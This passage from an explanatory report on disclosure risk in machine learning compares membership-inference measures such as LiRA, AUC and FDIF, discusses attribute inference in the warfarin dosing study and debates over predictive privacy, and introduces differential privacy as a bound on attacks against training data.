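A small gap can result from a weak attack as well as from a model that leaks little. Jayaraman and Evans (2019) and Giomi and colleagues stress that an attack can show only a minimum level of leakage, since a better one might find more. Smith and colleagues try to compensate by giving the simulated attacker everything in the record except one value, and describe the result as an upper bound on the share of vulnerable records. That bound is reasonable for attackers who look for the value with the highest confidence, but an attacker who also uses population statistics might do better.

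An average can also hide a few badly exposed people. Suppose a model has memorised 10 unusual patients among its 1,000 training records, and the attack gets all 10 right. It is right half the time for the other 990 and for 1,000 held-out patients. It would have guessed about 5 of the 10 correctly anyway, so the totals are 505 among training records and 500 among held-out ones. The ratio is 1.01, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about two times in five, so the difference would not be significant on any sensible test.

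DARE UK warns staff not to rely only on averages, because a low average risk can hide the exposure of a few people. Under traditional disclosure control, exposing a few people is never acceptable just because most are safe, which is why checkers routinely refuse to release the highest salary in a group. Smith and colleagues criticise researchers who report only average risk for the same reason.

Staff can look for such patients by comparing unusual patients in the training group with unusual patients in the held-out group. They might define "unusual" in advance, for example as a combination of age and diagnosis that fewer than 1% of patients have, and apply the same rule to both groups. If each group has 10 unusual patients and the attack is right for all 10 in the training group but only 5 in the held-out group, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 60 tries, so this comparison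 finds a problem that the overall test missed.

Testers have to set the rule for choosing a group of patients before they run the attack. If they run it first and then select the training patients it identified correctly, they will always find a group with a 100% success rate, even for a model that has memorised nothing. Narrower groups also have fewer members to compare. When only one patient stands out, there may be no similar person in the held-out data, and the tester needs a way to measure the risk to that single record.

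## Average success, rare records and the odds that an attacker is right

An average can hide a few exposed people in a test of membership inference too. Suppose a tester has the records of 1,000 patients whose data trained the hospital's model and 1,000 whose data did not. The attack identifies 10 of the training patients with certainty, never wrongly flags anyone, and cannot tell the other 1,990 people apart. If the attacker labels all of those 1,990 "non-member", the attack is right 1,010 times out of 2,000. That is an accuracy of 50.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing without the model. A tester who looked only at accuracy would pass this model, although the attack exposes ten patients.

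### What AUC leaves out

Accuracy depends on the cutoff the attacker chooses, so researchers often prefer a measure that covers every cutoff. They plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for each possible cutoff and measure the area under the curve, the AUC. DARE UK explains the AUC to staff as the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member than to a randomly chosen non-member. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

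In the example, the randomly chosen member is one of the ten exposed patients 1% of the time, and then always outranks the non-member. The rest of the time it is a coin toss, so

AUC = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

With groups of this size, an attack that assigned scores at random would reach an AUC of at least 0.505 about one time in three. But ten people picked at random from the 2,000 would all be members only about once in a thousand tries. The evidence that the model leaks is strong, but the AUC obscures it by also averaging over the 1,990 people about whom the attack has learned nothing.

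The same thing happens with real models. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) attacked models trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A single loss cutoff for all records had an AUC of 0.60, and offline LiRA had 0.56. But at one false alarm per 1,000 non-members, offline LiRA caught 3.3% of members, while the loss cutoff caught 0.1%, the same as guessing.

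This is why researchers report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. In the ten-patient example, that true positive rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the rate for guessing.

However, the measure needs many non-members. In *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models*, Preen and Smith ran LiRA on about 73,600 combinations of dataset, algorithm and settings, mostly for small medical tables. One of their datasets has only 583 patients, so 0.1% of its non-members is less than one person. They tested whether each attack identified more members than guessing would, and found a significant result for 451 combinations at a false positive rate of 1% and for 97 at 0.1%. Even if every attack were guesswork, a test at their 95% confidence level should give about 3,700 significant results by chance, so their test must be much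 stricter than that level implies. The low counts are therefore poor evidence that the other models are safe.

### Looking only at the extremes

DARE UK proposed another measure, FDIF ("frequency difference"), for attacks that are reliable only at high confidence. FDIF is the share of members among the tested records with the highest attack scores minus the share among those with the lowest. A random ranking gives 0 on average.

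DARE UK gives an example with 100 members and 100 non-members. The attack assigns a score of exactly 1 to 10 of the members and exactly 0 to 10 of the non-members, and scores the other 180 records at random. The AUC is 0.595. DARE UK sets the tails at 10% of the records and puts the FDIF at 1, but that value is right only for tails of 5%. A 10% tail holds 20 records, and only 10 of the top 20 are certain to be members. The other 10 come from the randomly scored records, half of which are members.

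| Size of each tail | Records in it | Expected members at the top | Expected members at the bottom | FDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 40 | 25 | 15 | 0.25 |

An FDIF of 0.5 is still impressive, since chance would produce it only about once in a thousand tries. Chance would produce an AUC of 0.595 about once in a hundred. DARE UK describes that AUC as within the range expected by chance, but its range extends three standard deviations in either direction, and an ordinary significance test would also have detected this attack.

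As the table shows, FDIF falls as the tails grow beyond the number of people exposed. For the ten patients among 2,000 records, it would be about 0.25 with tails of 1% and 0.03 with tails of 10%. The tester has to choose the tail size without knowing how many people are exposed. Preen and Smith now use 2%, 1% and 0.1%. They argue that an attacker usually knows some people who were not in the training data, and will prefer a model on which the attack's confident guesses about such people are right. In their experiments, FDIF was nearly always significant where the true positive rate was not. This result is somewhat suspect with tails of 0.1%, because 0.1% of a thousand records is a single record.

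The measures disagree less about how to rank models by risk. For one popular type of tree model, Preen and Smith found a rank correlation of 0.87 between AUC and FDIF with 1% tails, where 1 would mean identical rankings. AUC is therefore a reasonable way to compare two versions of a model, but some people may still be exposed even when it is low.

### From a flag to a probability

An attacker who has flagged somebody wants to know the attack's precision, the probability that the person really is a member. It depends on the two rates and on A, the share of members among the people the attacker checks:

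precision = (A × true positive rate) / (A × true positive rate + (1 − A) × false positive rate)

DARE UK gives the example of an attack that catches 80% of members and wrongly flags 20% of non-members, when one person in 100 was in the training data. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are members, and the attack flags 80 of them along with 1,980 of the 9,900 non-members. Only 80 of the 2,060 flagged people are members, a precision of about 4%.

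The table compares this attack with an invented one that uses a much stricter cutoff.

| Share of members among those checked | Catches 80%, wrongly flags 20% | Catches 5%, wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 98% |
| 10% | 31% | 85% |
| 1% | 4% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 5% |

The strict attack misses 95% of members, but the records it flags are far more likely to be members than those the loose attack flags. For a given share of members among the candidates, precision depends only on the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate, which is 4 for the loose attack and 50 for the strict one. Multiplying the odds of membership before the attack by this ratio gives the odds for a flagged record. If one candidate in 100 is a member, the odds start at 1 to 99, and a flag from the loose attack raises them to 4 to 99. The same rule applies to the likelihood ratio of about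 6 that LiRA gave for the 62-year-old smoker. That ratio implied an 86% probability of membership in the coin-toss game, but it would imply only 6% if one candidate in 100 were a member.

Jebreel and Sánchez tested LiRA on their CIFAR-10 models trained with standard precautions against overfitting. Its average precision fell from 98% when half the candidates were members to 91% when one in ten were and 67% when one in a hundred were. They used a very strict cutoff and chose it from shadow models alone, as a real attacker would have to.

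A depends on what the attacker already knows, so the model alone doesn't determine it. DARE UK suggests using the share of the population whose records trained the model, which suits an attacker who tests names from a telephone book. But suppose 200 patients of a cancer clinic joined a study, and the attacker knows that the politician was one of the clinic's 400 patients that year. A is then 50%, and the loose attack is right four times out of five. This attacker already knows about the cancer and would learn only whether the politician joined the study. Training on a small sample of a large population therefore protects people best against attackers who know little about them.

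Low precision also doesn't stop an attacker who needs no proof, such as the recruitment agency. At 4% precision, the flagged people are four times as likely as the average candidate to be members, and Jebreel and Sánchez accept that uncertain flags may still identify people to investigate further.

### Why unusual records stand out

So far the ten exposed patients could have been anyone. In practice they tend to be the unusual ones, and for simple models the reason can be written as a formula. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, worked it out for linear regression, assuming normally distributed data. They compared the loss on a patient's record when the record is in the training data with the loss when it is left out. For large samples the expected difference is approximately

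gap in loss ≈ 2 × ε² × h / (n − p)

Here ε is the difference between the patient's real result and the result that the true relationship predicts. The number h measures how far the patient's characteristics lie from the average, allowing for how much they vary and correlate. There are n records and p parameters.

In a regression that predicts blood pressure, with n − p equal to 1,000, a typical patient might have an ε of 10 and an h of 5, which gives a gap of 2 × 100 × 5 / 1,000 = 1. An unusual patient with an ε of 30 and an h of 20 has a gap of 36. Both factors have to be present. A patient with extreme characteristics whose blood pressure is exactly what those characteristics predict barely changes the model, because a model fitted to the other records would already predict that value. With ten times as many records, the gaps shrink to 0.1 and 3.6. More data reduce everyone's exposure,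 but the unusual patient's gap is still 36 times the typical patient's.

The effect is stronger in larger models. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, looked at the records that LiRA identifies most easily in image classifiers. The target model has a low loss on these records, while models that never trained on them have a high loss. These records are hard cases that the target model has learned individually.

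A tester can detect this without any shadow models. Suppose the hospital's model is badly wrong about 5% of held-out patients, and almost never that wrong about training patients. If the two groups were alike to begin with, about 5% of the training patients would also have been hard cases, and the model must have learned their answers. Dodd and colleagues measure this effect by choosing a loss that only one member in a thousand exceeds and counting the share of non-members above it. Across ten types of image classifier and four datasets, this share explained 94% of the variation in LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 80% for the AUC of the loss attack and 68% for the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data.

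The AUC of the loss attack closely predicted LiRA's success on the five language models that Dodd and colleagues trained, which had 10 million to about a billion parameters. They attribute this to repetition in large collections of text, where near-copies of a passage are common and one more copy makes little difference. Medical tables with a few rare patients are probably closer to the photographs, though Dodd and colleagues' main experiments did not include such tables.

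### Measuring the risk to one person

LiRA's success on a single record can be far from its average. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Aerni and colleagues in which, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack caught 4% of members on average but succeeded 99.9% of the time on one record.

To measure a false positive rate of one in a thousand directly for a single patient, a tester needs several thousand models trained without that patient's data. Testers therefore take shortcuts, and Jälkö and colleagues show that two common ones distort the result.

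One shortcut is to draw the training data for every shadow model from the same pool, usually half of it each time. Because the models share many records, they resemble each other more than models trained on fresh patients would. When each model uses half the pool, the variance from the choice of records is only about half what it should be. For the 62-year-old smoker, the log-odds from LiRA's shadow models had means of 4 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack would catch this patient 14% of the time, or 5% if the true variance is twice as large. Doubling the estimated variance corrects the error, but it overcorrects if some of the variation comes from randomness in training, which the choice of pool does not affect.

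The other shortcut is to pool all patients' likelihood ratios and apply one cutoff. A cutoff of 6 would wrongly flag the 62-year-old in about 3% of models trained without that patient. It would almost never flag the 78-year-old smoker, whose log-odds hardly depend on membership. The pooled false positive rate for the two is 1.5%, which is wrong for both patients. The people whose records change the model most can therefore also face more false alarms than the reported rate suggests. Jälkö and colleagues rescale each patient's score by comparing it with scores from models trained without that patient, so that one cutoff gives everyone the same false positive rate.

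Dorseuil and colleagues compute a risk score for every training record from the target model alone, without shadow models. They do this by applying their regression formula to the last layer of a neural network, which usually works like a regression. To test the scores, they trained 200 shadow models for each of eight combinations of data and model and found the 1% of records most vulnerable to LiRA. They then checked how many of these were among the 5% of records with the highest risk scores. Picking 5% of records at random would find about 5% of them.

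| Data and model | Found by the risk score | Found by the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, pretrained image model | 90% | 74% |
| House prices, neural network | 75% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, small neural network | 63% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, larger neural network | 37% | 24% |
| House prices, linear regression | 13% | 12% |
| Film reviews, last layer of a language model only | 8% | 11% |

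The poor result for linear regression is surprising, since the theory fits that model best. A likely explanation is that a regression on thousands of houses exposes hardly any of them, so chance largely determines which ones fall in the "most vulnerable" 1%. Computing the score takes at most a thousandth of the time needed to train the shadow models, so it is useful for deciding whom to examine first, but it misses too many people to show that the rest are safe.

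### Retraining changes who gets flagged

A list of exposed people may change when the attack is repeated, even if the list was made carefully. Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA twelve times on 50,000 photographs, changing only the random numbers. Each run trained 256 models on random halves of the photographs. They counted a photograph as vulnerable if the attack identified it as a member for at least one of the models trained on it, using a cutoff meant to wrongly flag one non-member in 100,000. Any two runs agreed on about half of the photographs that either had flagged. The attack flagged 4,833 photographs in at least one run, but only 367 in all twelve. When they also varied the model's design and training, the overlap between four different set-ups was 2.5%.

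Different attacks also disagree. Jebreel and Sánchez cite a comparison of six attacks in which only the simple loss cutoff, which uses no random numbers, flagged consistent sets of records across runs. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) proposes reporting both an attack's "coverage", the members it identifies in at least one of several runs, and its "stability", the members it identifies in every run. For language models, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that the verdict on a given text can change with the random seed that sets the order of the training data. Texts that the model processes late in training are easier to identify than early ones, so a person's exposure depends partly on where their text happens to fall in that order.

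The ranking of records by risk varies less between runs than the list of records above a cutoff. In Jebreel and Sánchez's experiment, the rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.83, and about 90% of the photographs that dropped out of the top 1% were still in the top 6%. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from small changes that move records near the cutoff across it. A facility that wants to protect the most exposed patients should choose a larger group than it thinks it needs, or combine several runs.

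For the people concerned, though, only the released model matters. Dorseuil and colleagues point out that one record and one model give a single outcome, in which the attack either identifies the person or fails to. Testers can estimate how often a training procedure exposes someone with this record, but that doesn't show whether the model the hospital published exposes them. If the attack identifies a patient in 5% of models, the published model may be one of those.

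The hospital also cannot solve the problem by deleting the most exposed patients' records and retraining, because other records then become exposed. Carlini and colleagues called this the "privacy onion effect", and it happened when Jayaraman and Evans retrained their hospital model.

### Every respondent or the average one

Official statisticians do not judge a release by its average risk, so one disclosive cell in 500 is enough to delay a table's release. Preen and Smith trace this tradition back to the 1850 US census, whose staff were told that answers were "not to be used in any way to the gratification of curiosity".

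Preen and Smith adapted three such rules to models built from decision trees. The first, a counterpart to the minimum cell size, counts how many other patients receive the same prediction as each training patient. The second compares the number of records with the number of parameters, as staff already do for regressions. The third checks for class disclosure, where predictions are so confident that they practically rule out an outcome for a whole group. Of the models that failed all three, 93% to 99% were also vulnerable to LiRA, depending on the measure. But this rule caught only about half of the vulnerable models. Preen and Smith therefore warn against reading "not unsafe" as "safe", and compare it to the verdict of "not proven" in some legal systems.

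DARE UK was cautious in a different way, using a "worst case" attack that receives the true answer for half of the members and non-members, learns from them how the target model treats each group, and then classifies the rest. No real attacker would have those answers. Across more than a million experiments on health data, this attack gave the most pessimistic estimates on average. The same model settings could also have an attack AUC of 0.5 on one dataset and 1.0 on another, so staff cannot approve a model just because a similar one passed before. Assuming a well-informed attacker does not solve the problem of averages, however, because an AUC can still fail to reveal that ten people are exposed.

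If staff applied the statisticians' rule literally, no model would ever leave the facility. Testing each of 1,000 training patients separately at the usual 5% level would make about 50 appear exposed even if the model had memorised nobody. Staff can demand stronger evidence for each patient, but then they need many more shadow models and may still miss someone who is exposed. DARE UK leaves open how to weigh the average against the worst-off patient. Its list of future work includes asking the public whether exposing one person would be acceptable if 99 others benefited.

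## Inferences about people who were not in the data

When staff compare an attack's success on training patients with its success on held-out ones, they may miss harm to the held-out patients, because they treat whatever the attacker learns about them as harmless. For example, studies established that smoking causes lung cancer, so anyone who sees a stranger smoking learns something about that stranger's health. An insurer can charge the stranger more even if the stranger took part in no study. If a model allows the same kind of inference equally well for everybody, the member gap is zero and the model passes the test.

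### Why no useful release can prevent all learning

The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a much stricter standard in 1977, which *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) quotes. Access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. For every fact F about every person, this means

Pr(F | background knowledge and the release) = Pr(F | background knowledge)

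The smoking studies break this rule. A doctor might have put a heavy smoker's chance of lung cancer at 1% before the studies and at 15% afterwards.

Ideally, a data release would reveal nothing about a person that an attacker could not have learned without it. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful release can guarantee this, because nobody can know what an attacker already knows. *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork, also discusses the problem. In Dwork's example, a woman keeps her height secret, and an attacker has heard only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Once someone publishes average heights by country, the attacker can work out her exact height, even if she is not Lithuanian and was never measured.

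The general proof works in a similar way. A useful release must contain something its readers could not have predicted. Suppose a hospital publishes a count ending in 7, and a patient's secret is that they stayed in ward 4 of ten wards numbered 0 to 9. The attacker has somehow obtained the last digit of the sum of these two numbers, which is 1 because 4 + 7 = 11. Before publication, this clue is equally compatible with all ten wards. Afterwards, the attacker can work out that the patient stayed in ward 4, because 4 is the only ward number that gives a sum ending in 1 when added to 7. The same construction works for any secret and any release with unpredictable content, however carefully the publisher protects its data.

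In practice nobody would have such a clue, because only someone who already knew both numbers could have made it. It is meant to show that no guarantee can hold against every possible attacker. Real inferences mostly rely on ordinary correlations, such as the one between smoking and cancer, and a data holder can still decide to prevent some of those inferences.

Researchers responded by comparing what a release reveals when it includes a person's record with what it would have revealed without that record, instead of comparing what an attacker knows before and after the release. Differential privacy and the member gap both use this with-and-without comparison. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) calls the before-and-after comparison problematic because it treats all general knowledge gained from a release as a privacy violation, including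 the knowledge that smoking causes cancer.

### Guessing genes from a dose of warfarin

Researchers have debated this distinction in the case of the blood thinner warfarin. Too little puts the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, account for part of the difference, so researchers build models to predict the dose from a patient's genes, age, weight and other details. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) used such a model in reverse to predict patients' genes from their doses.

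The data came from patients at 21 sites in nine countries. The records were already public, without names, and stood in for confidential ones. The team trained a linear regression on 2,644 patients and held out another 853. Their attacker knows a patient's stable dose and either a few personal details (age, race, height and weight) or everything except the genes. The attacker can query the model, and knows from published studies how common each value is and how large the model's errors tend to be. As in the version of this attack on models that output labels, the attacker weighs each candidate value by how common it is and how well the model's output fits the known result, which here means how close the predicted dose is to the real one. If the attacker does not know some of the patient's other details, the attack tries every possible value for them and adds up the weights for each gene variant.

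A patient can have one of three VKORC1 combinations, G/G, A/G or A/A. Suppose the model predicts 42 milligrams a week for a patient with G/G, 32 with A/G and 22 with A/A. If the patient actually takes 23, the attack picks A/A, the closest match, unless A/A is so rare that another combination is more likely overall.

| Way of guessing the VKORC1 variant | Patients guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common variant for everyone | 36% |
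| Attack on patients outside the training data | about 55% |
| Attack on patients in the training data | 58% |
| Model trained directly to predict the variant | about 63% |

For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor a model built to predict the variant was more accurate than guessing the most common variant, which was right for 75% of patients.

Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that the dosing model threatens genetic privacy because it lets an attacker beat the simple guess by 22 percentage points. They also concluded that it leaks information about the training patients in particular, because the attack was 3 points more accurate on them. With groups of this size, chance would produce a 3-point gap about once in 16 tries, but the gap persisted on average across 100 new divisions of the patients.

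Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, published the blog post "Statistical inference considered harmful" on 14 June 2016. *CS208 Spring 2022 Annotated Bibliography*, a course reading list by Honaker, Vadhan and Zhang (2022), places the post directly after the warfarin study as a response to such attacks. McSherry has distinguished "your secrets", which nobody could find out without your data, from "secrets about you". The link between warfarin doses and VKORC1 reveals secrets about you, since anyone could work out that link from other patients.

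Shokri and colleagues made the same point when explaining why they studied membership inference instead. If a model shows that a visible characteristic is associated with a genetic predisposition, it exposes everyone who has that characteristic, including people its creator has never heard of. The researchers concluded that the creator cannot prevent this if the model works on new people.

On the second conclusion, Francis and Wagner (2024) argued in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* that the fair baseline is the attack's success on patients outside the training data. Against that baseline, the attack's advantage is 3 points, which they called negligible, so by their account the study found no vulnerability.

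Nineteen of the 22 points seem to come from general relationships, and Jayaraman and Evans later found the same for most of what their attacks achieved. The 36% baseline also makes the attack's advantage look larger than it should. VKORC1 variants are distributed very differently among people of Asian, European and African ancestry, so an attacker who knew a patient's race and looked up published frequencies would have beaten 36% without any model.

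It is harder to say whether a 3-point difference is negligible. The attribute risk ratio is 58/55, or about 1.05, just above DARE UK's threshold of 1. Anonymeter's formula gives 0.03/0.45, as if the model had revealed the variants of about one training patient in 15. A regression with so few parameters probably didn't memorise any patient completely, and more likely overfitted slightly to all the training patients.

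Fredrikson and colleagues also trained versions of the model with differential privacy, which adds noise. At an epsilon of 1 or less, the attack did no better on patients in the training data than on other patients. Its advantage over the simple guess also shrank to about 5 points, because the noise obscured the link between gene and dose for both groups.

That blurring put patients at greater risk. The team simulated clinical trials on the 853 held-out patients and found that at an epsilon of 5 or less, the risk of death or other serious harm was up to 26% higher than with the standard fixed starting dose. Any model that protected patients' genes was more dangerous than that fixed dose, which requires no model. So a developer can reduce inferences about outsiders, contrary to what Shokri and colleagues concluded, but only by making the model perform worse.

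### Whether only the gap counts

Kenny and colleagues predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. Their predictions were as accurate with US census data protected by differential privacy as with the older data, which they took as a sign that the protection might not cover everyone. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that differential privacy should preserve this accuracy. They compared the predictions to concluding that a 40-year-old man who smokes has a raised risk of cancer. Scientists had established that link before he was born, and treating the inference as a breach would "define science to be a privacy attack".

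Turning this into a rule for models takes four premises.

1. Every useful release lets people learn something about others.
2. Data cannot leak anything about a person whose record they do not contain.
3. If an attacker could guess a participant's secret equally well without that participant's record, the participant lost nothing by taking part.
4. A release wrongs nobody if nobody lost anything by taking part.

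It follows that staff need to look only at the member gap.

Dwork and Naor's proof establishes the first premise, but a hospital that cannot prevent every inference can still refuse to publish a model that makes a particular one, such as predicting HIV status from shopping habits.

The principle that data cannot leak anything about an absent person holds only if that person is independent of the people in the data, a condition Francis and Wagner include. Relatives do not meet this condition. A father with two A copies of VKORC1 passes one to each child, so anyone who learns his genotype knows that none of his children is G/G.

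The premise about participants holds for each person individually but can fail for a group. Suppose all 40 workers at a factory contribute their records, and the model shows that people who work there usually have damaged hearing. Any one worker could withdraw without changing that result, but if all 40 withdrew, nobody could draw the conclusion. No worker's participation does harm by itself, but together they have revealed something they might have preferred to hide from a future employer. Han and Wang raise a related objection in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*. They argue that learning about one record from similar records, which they call "non-independent reasoning", can disclose private information if it is accurate enough, although differential privacy assumes that it never does.

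The last premise is a moral claim, and the mathematics does not support it. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff rejected it in 2021 with the concept of predictive privacy. On Mühlhoff's definition, someone violates a person's or group's predictive privacy by predicting sensitive information about them from the data of many other people, without their knowledge or against their will, if the prediction leads to decisions that affect someone's wellbeing or freedom. The person need not have contributed any data, and the prediction need not be right. An employer who turns down an applicant because a model wrongly predicts depression still violates the applicant's predictive privacy.

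Defenders of the gap can reply that the employer is the one who does wrong, that the law should deal with the employer, and that science would become impossible if researchers had to answer for every use of a correlation. This reply works well for a published fact such as the danger of smoking, which has many good uses and could not have been kept secret for long. It works less well for a model that predicts one person's depression from ten harmless details, since the employer could not easily have made that prediction without the model, and the data holder loses control of the model once it is public.

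*Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) separates the two issues in its own version of the smoker's story, about a woman called Alice. It argues that when a study of other people reveals something about Alice, the question is whether anyone should disclose such facts about people with her characteristics, regardless of whose records produced them. Its privacy measure covers only the effect of a person's own record. This also seems the most defensible way to interpret the member gap. A zero gap is good evidence that taking part was safe, but it does not show whether releasing the model is fair to everyone it can make predictions about.

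### When a whole group is exposed

Statistical offices treat class disclosure, in which a table reveals something about every member of a group, as a problem even if the table identifies nobody. Ritchie and colleagues give the examples "all the students showed traces of THC in their systems", which reveals cannabis use, and "none of the patients in the higher income brackets contracted the disease". *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* goes further and counts it as attribute disclosure if a dataset shows that 99 of 100 people in Alice's zip code smoke, even though she might be the exception.

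Official practice is therefore to ban statements about everyone in a group but tolerate general relationships. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a statement about 99 out of 100 people is nearly as informative as one about all 100. Ritchie and colleagues attribute part of the difference in attitude between computer scientists and data holders to public trust. Computer scientists tend to count how often an attacker is right, while data holders want nobody even to think they have identified someone.

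Preen and Smith turn the ban on class disclosure into a rule for models. A model breaks the rule if, for any record, it gives some outcome a probability below k/n, where k is the smallest count that staff allow in a table and n is the number of training records. With a minimum count of 10 and 1,000 training records, the cutoff is 1%. A model would fail if it gave a patient a 99.5% chance of heart disease, because that leaves a 0.5% chance of no heart disease. They admit that the rule may look too strict, but note that the cutoff is small in practice.

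DARE UK leaves groups out of its attack tests and deals with them when a project is approved. It asks early whether the data cover people who might face discrimination. It also recommends that ethics and data-governance committees consider a range of risks, that members of the public join the approval process, and that licences for the finished model include extra clauses. A committee could therefore refuse a project even if its model would have had no member gap. But the committee has to foresee the harmful inference before the model is trained, with no measurement to help it.

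### A clinic, a country and a branch

Three hypothetical models show how much the results can differ between definitions of disclosure risk. In each example, the attacker uses the model to guess that everyone in a certain group has a certain condition.

| Model | Group and condition | Correct, training records | Correct, held-out records | Member gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small clinic | Former tannery workers, lung disease | 27 of 30 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
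| A whole country | Overweight people over 70, high blood pressure | 36,000 of 50,000 | 360 of 500 | 0 |
| Tree with a uniform branch | Smokers over 60 who handled asbestos, lung disease | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 4 points |

All three break Dalenius's rule, since the attacker learns something in each. Whether any of them violates predictive privacy can't be determined at release, because that depends on who later uses the model and for what. For example, a doctor might use the asbestos branch to offer patients a scan, while an insurer might use it to refuse them cover.

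The clinic passes the member gap test, but with only ten held-out workers, the true rate among workers not in the data could be from 60% to 98%. The result also depends on whom staff hold out. If they compared the clinic's workers with people of the same age elsewhere, of whom perhaps 15% have the disease, the gap would be 75 points. That gap would show how much outsiders could learn from the release about this town's workers, which in a small enough population is nearly the same as learning about each worker individually. It would not show that the model memorised anyone.

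Traditional rules would block the clinic's result, because only three training patients in the group do not have lung disease and a facility with a minimum count of 10 would refuse to release a table with a count that small. Jebreel and colleagues would be less worried, because the data do not cover the whole population and a worker can plausibly deny being in them. That denial gives little protection here, because nine of the ten workers outside the data also have the disease.

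The national model looks safest on nearly every measure. Each person is one record among millions and the smallest count in the group is 14,000, so neither the member gap nor the counting rules would flag it. But it allows guesses about more people than the other two models combined. Whether it is the most troubling of the three or unobjectionable depends on whether one thinks such guesses can wrong people.

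National data become sensitive when broken down finely. The US census publishes tables for blocks that may have only a few residents. The Census Bureau attacked its own 2010 tables by reconstructing individual records and linking them to names and addresses to infer race and ethnicity. Francis and Wagner report that with perfect linking data, 75% of the Bureau's guesses were right and the attack covered 64% of people. Francis then assigned everyone the majority race and ethnicity of their block, which was also right 75% of the time and covered 98% of people. This method was always right in blocks where everyone had the same race and ethnicity, which held about 11% of people.

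Statisticians would call the result in those blocks class disclosure. Francis argued that it should not count as a privacy violation, because the Bureau considers it acceptable to publish each block's majority. The Bureau's researchers later agreed about people who belong to that majority. They revised their attack to identify people whose attributes could be inferred without relying on the majority. It was 95% right about a much smaller group, residents who were the only person of their sex and age band in a block whose tables fitted only one set of records. With publicly available linking data, this group came to about 908,000 people. Francis and Wagner accept that this is a real vulnerability, though arguably not a serious risk.

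The definitions differ most sharply on the uniform branch. Its gap of 4 points would not be significant with 25 people on each side, so a tester would pass it. Preen and Smith's rule fails it because the model gives the other outcome a probability of zero. A tester can still use the gap to tell a real relationship from an accident. If the tree had grouped 25 sick people together by chance, the disease would be no more common than average among held-out patients who fit the same description. With an average of 40%, the gap would be 60 points.

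A branch whose training records all share one diagnosis also reveals slightly more about members than about outsiders. An attacker who knows that a neighbour was in the training data and fits the branch's description can be certain of the neighbour's diagnosis. The attacker can be only about 96% sure of the diagnosis of an outsider who fits the same description.

Developers can easily remove the certainty by adding one imaginary patient with each outcome to every branch. A branch of 25 patients who all had the same outcome then gives that outcome a probability of 26/27, or about 96%, and the other outcome about 4%, which is above a 1% cutoff. This protects against people who can only query the model, but someone with full access may still find the original counts in the file.

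Some uniform branches, in which everyone has the same outcome, reveal nothing, such as one in which no man has ovarian cancer. Others are the kind of result the research is meant to find, such as that nobody with a certain gene gets a certain disease. Someone has to look at each branch to decide whether it is a disclosure risk, and a large forest may contain thousands of them. Ritchie and colleagues consider it unresolved whether any single branch matters when there are so many, each produced by a small variation in patients' details.

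## Differential privacy as a limit on every attack

Attacking a finished model, or counting the patients in each of its branches, finds only the weaknesses the tester looks for. A model with no member gap today may fail against an attack published next year. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, instead restricts the training procedure so that no single record can change the result much. Every attack on a model starts from that result, so the restriction also limits attacks nobody has invented yet.

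### What the definition requires

Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a certain patient's record and the other does not. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Jayaraman and Evans call epsilon (ε) the privacy budget and delta (δ) the failure probability. Leaving delta aside, one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is 1.1 at an epsilon of 0.1, 2.7 at 1 and 2,981 at 8. DARE UK's glossary mistakenly gives this limit as "a factor of ε". At an epsilon of 0 the record changes nothing, so the factor must be 1 rather than 0. Developers usually set delta below one divided by the number of training records.

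Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many of its patients smoke. The count is 57 with a certain patient's record and 56 without it. Before publishing, the hospital adds a random number, which is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on.

| Published count | Probability with the patient | Probability without the patient | Ratio |
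|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| 56 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 57 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2 |
| 58 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 2 |
| 59 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 2 |

The ratio is always 2 or one half, so epsilon is ln 2, or about 0.69, and delta is 0. Seeing "58" can at most double a reader's odds that the patient was in the data, even if the reader knows every other record.

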